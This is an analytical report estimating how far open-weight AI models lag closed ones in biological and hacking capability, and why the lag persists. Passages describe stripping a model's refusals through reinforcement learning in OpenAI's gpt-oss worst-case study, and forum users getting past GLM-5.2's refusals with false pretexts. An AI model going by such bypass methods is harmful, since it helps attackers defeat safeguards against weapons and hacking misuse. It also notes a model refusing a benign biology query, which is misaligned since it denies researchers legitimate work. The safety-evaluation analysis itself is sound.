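Open-weight models probably reached the level of biological ability that first worried AI companies about 6 to 13 months after closed models did, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. The evidence for this estimate is much weaker than the evidence for the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking. AISI measured the hacking lag by running the same tests on open and closed models and finding when the open models matched the closed ones, but no public study seems to have done this for biology. The biology estimate relies on scattered comparisons and the dates when companies tightened their own safeguards.

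### What testers can measure

Testers can run a model's exploits to see whether they work. Nobody can responsibly test a biological or chemical weapon that way, so testers measure skills that a weapon-maker and an ordinary scientist would both need.

The simplest tests use exam-style knowledge questions, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. But these miss troubleshooting, which is a large part of successful laboratory work, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, therefore built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety. The test has 322 questions, for example about what has gone wrong in an experiment, and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

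Uplift trials come closest to measuring harm. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well each group does. These trials are slow, so the models are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

Closed models passed human experts on the first two kinds of test some time ago. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the latest OpenAI model scored about 61%. AISI found that models outperform PhD-level experts in both biology and chemistry at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work.

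These tests don't date the lag well, partly because the older ones no longer distinguish between models. On the hardest part of GPQA, CAISI scored the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9% and Claude Mythos Preview at 92.9%, each with a standard error of about two points. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 got 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%. That gap is about two standard errors, which is suggestive, but the test mixes three sciences and has no obvious connection to weapons.

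The VCT still distinguishes between models, but the best score rose slowly for a while, from 43.8% in April 2025 to 52.0% a year later, when SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that pace, a two-point error in an open-weight model's score would change its estimated lag by three months.

Closed models also refuse many of these questions, which makes them harder to compare with open-weight models. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a test on human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio scores only the answered questions, which is sensible but can mislead. Suppose a closed model refuses 35 questions out of 100 and gets 42 of the other 65 right. Its score is 42% if refusals count as wrong and 65% if they are excluded. An open-weight model that answers all 100 and gets 55 right is 13 points ahead by the first method and 10 points behind by the second. Opus 4 did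 better on the pathogen test than GPT-5.5, but its score covers less than a tenth of the questions, and they may have been the easy ones.

CAISI reported how far GLM-5.2 lags in general ability and in hacking, but not in biology. In 2026 SecureBio launched a public dashboard of its scores for models from nine companies over more than three years. The dashboard's Bio Capabilities Index uses the same method as Epoch's general index. Someone could use it to calculate a biology lag much as Epoch does, though the refusal problem would remain.

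There is even less public evidence on chemistry, and not enough for a separate estimate. OpenAI treats biological and chemical risk as one category, but all eight tests in its main study of an open-weight model concern biology.

### When closed models arrived

Without a clear test, the best dates for the closed arrival are those on which companies declared that a model might be dangerous.

Anthropic was first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter protections against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make such weapons. That was its danger threshold, though it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it.

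OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It was the first system OpenAI treated as "High" in biology, a label for models that could give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model. Treating it as High was also a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason, because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

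These declarations show when companies were no longer sure their models fell below the threshold, which depends on each company's caution as well as its models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High only a month before Anthropic acted, even though o3 already outscored most virologists at troubleshooting. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model it treated as High in biology "like other recent models", that level had become ordinary for closed models.

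Closed models have since moved towards a higher threshold. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that its existing methods might soon be unable to give a clear answer. Nobody has publicly tested whether an open-weight model has reached that threshold.

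### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after its first High classification. Before the release, it tried to find out what an attacker could do with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

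The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without hurting its general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. They trained the biology version to answer biology and chemistry questions and to spot mistakes in laboratory protocols. They also trained it with a web browser, since earlier work had shown that browsing raises biology scores substantially.

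They compared it with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI's own four tests gave these results:

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice answers | 80% | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
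| ProtocolQA | The error in a laboratory protocol | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Causes of failure in unpublished protocols | – | Lower | Clearly higher |

The modified model beat the expert score on the long written answers but stayed below it at finding errors in protocols, even after the extra practice. SecureBio ran four more tests, including the VCT. On average the modified model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Asking many copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer didn't help. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in the model's original training, but this made no visible difference either.

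The hacking version improved much less. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and blocked websites that carried the solutions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it stayed below o3 on every test. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that solving three-quarters of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker searching open-source code in private might accept that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably wouldn't.

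Removing refusals and adding a browser had produced most of the gains in biology, but neither helped with hacking. The original model had never refused a hacking task, and browsing gave useful information only 4% of the time. The hacking version mostly failed for general reasons. It managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too early on promising approaches.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. OpenAI judged that the release might slightly increase freely available biological capability but would not advance the frontier much, and this judgment contributed to its decision to publish.

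The study is unusually thorough, but it has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what attackers could already get from those and probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. Their training sets were small, and some scores had error margins of several points. Most of the tests used harmless substitutes for the steps that matter. Like Bengio and colleagues, they warned that many small increases could add up to a large risk.

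Some of the study's findings went out of date quickly. It describes every model OpenAI had evaluated as meaningfully below High in hacking, but thirteen months later GLM-5.3 was turning browser security fixes into working exploits. The weaknesses OpenAI found in 2025 were in planning and using tools, and later models got better at both through general training. An attacker gained far more hacking capability by waiting a year for better open-weight models than by spending a million dollars, which added almost nothing.

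In biology, the study's comparison model, o3, is also out of date. The best closed models now score about 17 points higher on the VCT. An attacker would now choose newer open-weight models over gpt-oss, and no comparable worst-case test of them in biology seems to be public. Anyone using a newer model can make the changes that mattered most for gpt-oss, which were adding a browser and removing refusals. A browser is easy to add, and some newer models hardly refuse in the first place.

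### Later tests of open-weight models

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. An independent safety evaluation published later that year found that its dual-use abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in the few months before it. Kimi K2.5 also refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. The evaluators called their work preliminary. OpenAI already treated its models of that generation as High, a level at which it considered special protections necessary. If the abilities really were similar, an open-weight model had reached that level.

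In July, SaferAI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. "A few months" is imprecise, and this is a second-hand account from the trade press. But GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, so a model a few months behind it would match closed models from around the start of 2026, which were well past the point where companies had begun taking precautions. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

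CAISI instead measured how willing GLM-5.2 was to answer sensitive biology questions, and in how much detail. It answered more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than the other Chinese ones. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI didn't score whether the answers were correct, so this result can't show when an ability became available. It does suggest that GLM-5.2's refusal training is easier to get past than the protections around an American closed model.

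A small comparison from September 2026 suggests that open-weight and closed models can perform similarly in ordinary use. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), two scientists asked several models to research a benign question about preparing clinical samples, and one of the scientists, an expert on the subject, graded the answers. At the same effort setting, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 both got 75%, GLM-5.3 got 70% and a newer version of DeepSeek V4 Pro got 60%. At maximum effort, Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek model reached 85%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. One question graded by one person is weak evidence about the lag, but the refusal shows how safeguards may lead honest researchers to switch to open-weight models.

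### Dating the open arrival

The lag depends on which closed and open dates one pairs:

| Comparison | Closed date | Open date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified gpt-oss matches o3 on SecureBio's tests | 16 April 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 3.6 months |
| Kimi K2.5 scores like models treated as High | 22 May or 17 July 2025 | January 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 is a few months behind GPT-5.5 | 22 May or 17 July 2025 | 16 June 2026 | 11 to 13 months |

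Only the gpt-oss figure comes from the same testers running the same tests on both models. But it concerns a level that OpenAI considered safe to release, and the match is an average over four tests.

The other rows concern the level that worried companies. January 2026 is the better estimate of when an open-weight model reached it, because it is based on a direct comparison with closed models. Readers who doubt the preliminary evaluation of Kimi K2.5 can use June 2026 as a cautious later limit. GLM-5.2 came out that month, and in July SaferAI judged it only a few months behind the closed frontier.

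Even January may be too late a date for open-weight models. It is based on positive evidence that an open-weight model matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's, whereas those companies acted when they could no longer rule out danger. By their standard, an open-weight model from the autumn of 2025 might already have qualified if anyone had tested one thoroughly, and the lag could be well under six months. But closed developers had these abilities in-house for some weeks before release, and counting from then would lengthen the lag. Some developers also filter biology out of their training data, which could keep a particular open-weight model behind in this field even when it matches closed ones elsewhere.

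By December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are well beyond Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2 in general ability, so it would be surprising if none of them matched what Claude Opus 4 could do in biology in May 2025. It is much less clear when the first open-weight model reached that level.

### Do high scores help a novice?

The strongest reason to doubt that this matters much is that test scores may be a poor measure of practical help. SecureBio, whose tests most leading companies use, calls it an open question how scores translate into real-world risk. Someone who gets an expert-level answer from a model still has to do the physical work, and a beginner may not notice when the answer is wrong.

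Laboratory trials support this objection. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. They estimated that AI made success on a task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have had no effect or even slightly reduced success. A ten-person trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) was also inconclusive. In both trials, participants sometimes lost time to incorrect answers and lacked the basic skills to use the correct ones.

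The effect is much larger for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They still did worse than the models alone, so they didn't get the full benefit of the models' abilities. This shortfall is presumably larger in a wet laboratory.

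The laboratory trial tested closed models from mid-2025, and open-weight models reached about the same level some months later. The trial is therefore a fair guide to how much a downloaded model could have helped a novice in early 2026, and its result is somewhat reassuring about that period. However, its range extends to 2.62, which doesn't exclude substantial help even from the models tested. The trial is a weaker guide to late 2026 because models have improved since.

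Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because people with some training can ask better questions and are more likely to catch a model's mistakes. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, 33 PhD-level biologists did a planning exercise. Those with the model averaged 0.64 on the grading scale, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. SecureBio thought the cautious, high-level answers it got from GPT-5.5 would be of limited help to novices but might still help experienced people choose a direction. The published laboratory trials seem to have left out people with some training, so nobody knows how much a downloaded model would help them in the lab.

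## Why do open-weight models catch up, and will the lag last?

Open-weight developers have trailed closed ones by months while using far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Whether the lag lasts depends on how the smaller companies make up for having less computing power.

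### The falling cost of a given ability

Part of the explanation is the access effect, in which a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. By Mozilla's count, the price of using the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. This is only a loose guide to the cost of training a model, because the figure is for running one, and competition among sellers also pushed that price down.

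A rough calculation shows how much this explains. Suppose better algorithms and chips make each dollar of training three times as effective every year, and suppose every developer also triples its spending. Effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. If one developer always has *R* times less of it than another, and effective computing power grows by a factor *G* each year, the poorer developer reaches any given level later by

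*L = log R / log G* years

With *R* = 10 and *G* = 9, the lag is 1.05 years, or about 13 months. The observed lag in general ability is nearer four months, which corresponds to *R* = 9^(4/12), or about 2.1. Open-weight developers are therefore doing about as well as if they had half the computing power of closed developers, rather than a tenth, so something else makes up for a factor of roughly five. Both threefold figures are assumptions, but slower growth would leave even more to explain.

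Open-weight models may catch up partly because of how companies divide their computing power between training models and serving customers. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that people in China took up AI later, so Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve and could use more of their computing power for training. That advantage may be shrinking, since demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers.

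### Published methods and moving staff

Developers learn from each other through papers, gossip and hiring. Academic work in late 2024 described a way for models to keep track of long texts with less computation. By mid-2026, Kimi K3 used it, and Alibaba's Qwen models and Nvidia's Nemotron had adopted related designs. *GLM-5* (2026) describes much of Z.ai's training recipe, including a corpus of 27 trillion tokens weighted early towards code and reasoning, and a middle phase that extended the length of text the model could handle from 4,000 tokens to 200,000.

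Sometimes knowing that a capability is possible is enough for other developers to reproduce it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team with only a broad description of how it worked built a similar protein predictor, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the computation. Reasoning models spread in the same way after OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though its o1 figure is speculative.

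Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold disadvantage, because rich companies copy too. American companies can read papers from DeepSeek and Moonshot as easily as Chinese companies can. Researchers also move in both directions, and pay probably favours the closed companies. A junior scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and perhaps $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Copying also doesn't remove the need for experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu still use more computing on those than on their final training runs.

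Lambert puts more weight on copying. He thinks American companies spend heavily on finding the next big step, while Chinese ones mostly aim to catch up, which is cheaper. The two views differ less than they seem to. Copying explains well why nobody falls years behind, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the lag is only a few months.

### Distillation

A developer can also train its model on answers from a rival's stronger one. It sends the stronger model many questions and keeps the good answers, so the stronger model does the hard work once and the developer can reuse the results as often as it likes. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 bilingual examples for training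 one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters, which wrote the article, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that this kind of training had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The practice is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The agencies listed which American model each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement"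 of these companies' strategy, as quoted by the security news site CyberScoop.

China's commerce ministry answered the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique companies everywhere use, and that some American firms have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The ministry also promised countermeasures if Washington acted. In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, which is awkward because the same statement called the practice widespread in both countries. The two sides were closer in private talks in Chengdu in July, where Chinese officials said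 they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments.

People disagree more about how much distillation helps Chinese companies than about whether they do it. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert thinks it contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3's ability.

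Epoch AI went through what public evidence exists:

- Distillation needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning skill to smaller models. MiniMax allegedly held at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which at perhaps 10,000 tokens each would come to 100 billion.
- The saving varies a lot by test. Distilled models needed several times less pretraining computation to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, and hundreds of times less or better on mathematics problems.
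- Small models can't absorb everything. R1 itself scored 71.5% on those science questions. A distilled model of nearly the same working size got 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters got 33.8%.
- Distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere.

Its weak guess is that distillation narrows the tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. In the rough calculation above, that alone would account for most of the missing factor of five. I would not rely on this match, since both numbers are uncertain.

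Timing also weakens the strongest claims. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Fable 5 became available to the public only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could have used its outputs in the last stage of training but hardly throughout.

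Hacking ability is a better test. The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why K3 did well in general but badly at exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests and any data set collected from Claude would contain few answers to them. If that is right, a closed developer's safeguards also slow the spread of the abilities they restrict. The effect didn't last long, though. Four weeks after K3's announcement, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was far better than K3 at writing exploits. Z.ai is on the American list too and could have got some blocked answers through jailbreaks, but it says the skill came from more training.

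Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation. If distillation were the main reason open-weight models catch up, the lag should then grow. So far it hasn't. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier when its weights came out in November than K3 had been in July. But this evidence covers only one developer over a few months, and Moonshot could have collected its data before any improvement in detection.

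### Post-training

GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training, the training that follows pretraining, can improve a model without a new base model. Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2, and its model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to post-training. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the score rose from 46.2% to 66.9%, which removed 38% of the failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, the score with tools rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, which removed 17% of the failures. The larger gain in software engineering is roughly what one would expect if post-training improves skills more than it adds knowledge.

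SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) describes how the practice worked:

1. AI agents built simulated developer workstations, modelled on real software projects.
2. The agents wrote programming exercises for each one, some of which took days to complete.
3. A separate "judge" agent checked that each exercise could be solved.
4. GLM-5.3 attempted the exercises, and automated scoring told the training process which attempts to reinforce.

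Agents did much of the work that would otherwise have required expensive engineers, and Z.ai built the training system on two open-source tools. The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 took about two months. In April, Epoch AI had argued that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would move on in the meantime. Post-training an existing base avoids some of that delay. Moonshot did much the same with K3.1 Pro.

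Post-training may help closed companies more in the long run. In his mid-2026 forecasts on Interconnects, Lambert argues that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that resemble users' real ones, and that companies whose tools millions of professionals use every day see more of those tasks. These companies might eventually train directly on users' feedback. He calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate.

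### What lengthens the lag

Chips are the most obvious constraint. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and on 16 November Washington said it would tighten them. Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. But Chinese developers can get around the controls by renting computing abroad, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips. The difference in training computation between open-weight models and the frontier has already grown somewhat, but the lag has not grown to match, so efficiency has made up for it so far.

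A lack of money may slow open-weight developers sooner than a lack of chips. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, with their models affected three to nine months later. DeepSeek raised its prices in August, by 2.3 to 4.6 times for output text, in what Mozilla counts as the first list-price rise for an open model. But cheap open-weight models also reduce what closed developers can charge and therefore what they can invest, which slows the frontier and shortens the lag.

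Closed developers can keep their best models to themselves or share them only with selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Rivals then can't distil those models, but the lag will look shorter for a while if it is counted from public release.

Open-weight developers can also stop publishing. Alibaba has kept its strongest models closed since mid-2024 while releasing the weights of most others. In July 2026 it announced that Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would have open weights, which Lambert saw as a major change. Four months later it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Mark Zuckerberg praised open models in a 2024 essay, but Meta later planned a closed flagship, then said it would "eventually" publish versions of it. Baidu became more open after DeepSeek-R1 appeared.

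Lambert thinks Chinese companies first published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback abroad. Those reasons weaken as the companies gain paying customers, but politics currently favours openness. Xi Jinping spoke in favour of open source at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July, and the hosts of ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interpreted his speech as a firm commitment to keeping models open.

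The lag depends on the best model that anyone publishes, so one company's decision to stop publishing has a limited effect. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the lag on 3 December would have been at most 177 days instead of 93, because Amazon's Ergo was available and Raschka puts it 177 days behind. That difference of up to 84 days is still large, and it depended on one company's decision. The lag would grow to years only if every strong developer stopped publishing its models.

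Developers more often delay publication briefly. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for further safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Those 12 days are almost a fifth of the model's 64-day lag.

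### Extending the line

It is tempting to fit a trend to past lags and read off the date when they reach zero. Mozilla's fit to METR's time horizons makes this easy. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and for open-weight models it doubles every 3.9 months. In one month open-weight models therefore gain 1/3.9 of a doubling, which took closed models 5.5/3.9 = 1.41 months. They cover 1.41 months of closed progress in each month, so the lag shrinks by 0.41 months per month. Starting from 4.4 months, the lag after *t* months is

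*L(t) = 4.4 − 0.41t*

Under this formula, the lag reaches zero after 10.7 months, in the summer of 2027, and open-weight models are five months ahead about a year later. Such a lead is hard to believe, because open-weight developers catch up partly by copying and distilling, which stops working once no one is ahead of them.

The result is also very sensitive to the open-weight doubling time, which rests on few models:

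| Open-weight doubling time | Change in lag each month | Lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | −0.57 months | Open ahead by 2.5 months |
| 3.9 months (Mozilla) | −0.41 months | Open ahead by 0.5 months |
| 4.5 months | −0.22 months | 1.7 months |
| 5.5 months | None | 4.4 months |
| 6.5 months | +0.15 months | 6.2 months |

The date of one such forecast has already passed. In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted the lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and found that it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend line and forecast, half in jest, that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the related Progress Index.

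Dborin had explained in the same article why the line would probably fail. When he repeated the exercise on 18 tests, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other tests had grown moderately. An index weighted towards coding therefore makes the lag appear to be shrinking overall.

The lag falls sharply with each strong open-weight release, then grows until the next one. If K3 had still been the best open-weight model on 4 November, the lag would have been 195 days, but K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. New closed models make the next drop harder to achieve, and some introduce a new kind of ability, as o1 did with reasoning in 2024 and Mythos Preview did with exploits in 2026.

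Whether the lag seems to be shrinking or growing depends heavily on the starting point. On the version of the Intelligence Index that yaroslavvb used, the lag was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024. On the 17 tests used in *How far behind are open models*, it was narrowest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 one month later. A trend measured from the first point would show the lag shrinking, while one measured from the second would show it growing. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

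### Stable, shrinking or widening

Cloutier and colleagues make the most developed case for a shrinking lag. They divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each of which began when a closed company made a major advance that others then worked out and copied. They find that open-weight models matched the first closed model of each period in about half the time it took in the period before. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning period and 4.8 months in the agent period. If the pattern held, it would take two to three months in the next.

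Three periods are a small sample, and the halving depends on which model one counts from. The 4.8 months run from Claude Opus 4.5. Measured from GPT-5.2, which did better on the study's own tests, the lag is 6 months, a fall of less than a third from 8.5. Open models that matched the one that opened a period also still trailed the frontier, since closed companies had advanced by then. Still, the claim of faster copying fits what Z.ai and Moonshot did in 2026. Some analysts went further after Kimi K3 and told Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, that it could narrow the American lead within weeks.

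The case for a stable lag starts with its history. Epoch AI describes the lag as roughly constant, and Dborin's 18-test average supports this. The case also rests on how followers respond to the size of the gap. They speed up when closed developers pull ahead, because there is more to copy and distil, and slow down as they get close, because they have to invent more themselves. Lambert has described open models on Interconnects as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

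Lambert still expects closed companies to draw clearly ahead eventually because of their money and user data, though he admits that the evidence has gone against this view so far. After Kimi K3, he cut his estimate of the lag to three to five months, from the six to nine that people had been debating. He also now thinks it more likely that Chinese developers will take the lead outright. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, even though his company benefits from looking close.

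Over the next year, the lag in general ability seems most likely to vary between about two and six months. There is little evidence beyond fitted trend lines that it will fall steadily to zero. A sharp widening is more plausible. The most likely cause, according to Epoch AI, is that companies with the most computing power can run more copies of the best models on their own research. Epoch AI judged the resulting speed-up noticeable but modest in April, but it could become large within a few years. The lag would then grow even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

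## How quickly do public weights turn into real misuse?

The release lag ends when the weights go online, but misuse can begin earlier or much later. For ordinary hacking in 2026, the delay seems to have been short. Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release in June, criminals were sharing ways to get around its refusals, and British and American agencies say the current rise in AI-run attacks began between August and October. Within two months of GLM-5.3's release, researchers showed that its more advanced exploit writing worked against real software, but no public report seems to tie a real attack of that kind to an open-weight model.

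### What an attacker needs besides the weights

An attacker who has downloaded a model also needs a machine to run it, software that lets the model act on other computers, a way past its refusals, and enough skill and motive to carry out an attack.

Refusals are the easiest obstacle to get past. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, people on Russian-language forums reported that a simple false pretext was often enough to get past GLM-5.2's refusals, and some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits.

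Hardware is harder to get. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in a computer's fast memory. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3*, and they take up 1,508 GB uncompressed. Volunteers and companies publish compressed versions that store each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. Kimi K3 is much larger, presumably with the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3.1 Pro, its further-trained successor. The right-hand column below is an estimate that assumes K3 compresses the way GLM-5.3 does.

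| Version | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1,508 GB | 5,600 GB |
| About 8 bits per number | 801 GB | 3,000 GB |
| About 4 bits per number | 467 GB | 1,700 GB |
| Smallest available | 217 GB | 800 GB |

Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer, costs a little over €10,000 with 512 GB of memory. It could just about load the 4-bit version of GLM-5.3, but no version of K3. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a set-up of eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips "in a warehouse somewhere". Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so eight could hold the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3, which is the same size as GLM-5.2. An organised criminal group could afford eight H200s, but few teenagers could.

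Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits it would need roughly 200 GB of memory. The blogger jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run it day and night, and that it can carry out attacks with hardly any human involvement. The British, American and Japanese government tests described earlier did not cover Flash, so there is much less evidence for jyn's claim about its ability than for the claim about what it costs to run.

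### Does the frontier still reach home computers within a year?

In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its research on the subject, includes this finding and no later update to it.

The leading open-weight models of 2026 don't fit on such a card. A top gaming card of 2025 has 32 GB of memory, while the smallest version of GLM-5.3 is about seven times that size and the smallest version of K3 would be about 25 times. So the release lags of two to six months measured for these models don't measure how long it takes for the same capabilities to become usable at home.

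This doesn't refute the 2025 finding, which concerned smaller models. Small models have kept improving too, and the best may still trail the frontier by only a year. If they do, a gaming card in December 2026 can run something about as good as the best closed models of December 2025, which predate the jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026. The abilities of Mythos Preview would then reach home computers around April 2027. But this estimate assumes that a pattern more than a year old still holds, and general test scores are a poor guide to whether a small model can carry out a long attack.

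Home hardware matters less than it used to because most users of large open-weight models rent access to them. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Prices are too low to stop most attackers, as AISI's runs on a simulated network showed.

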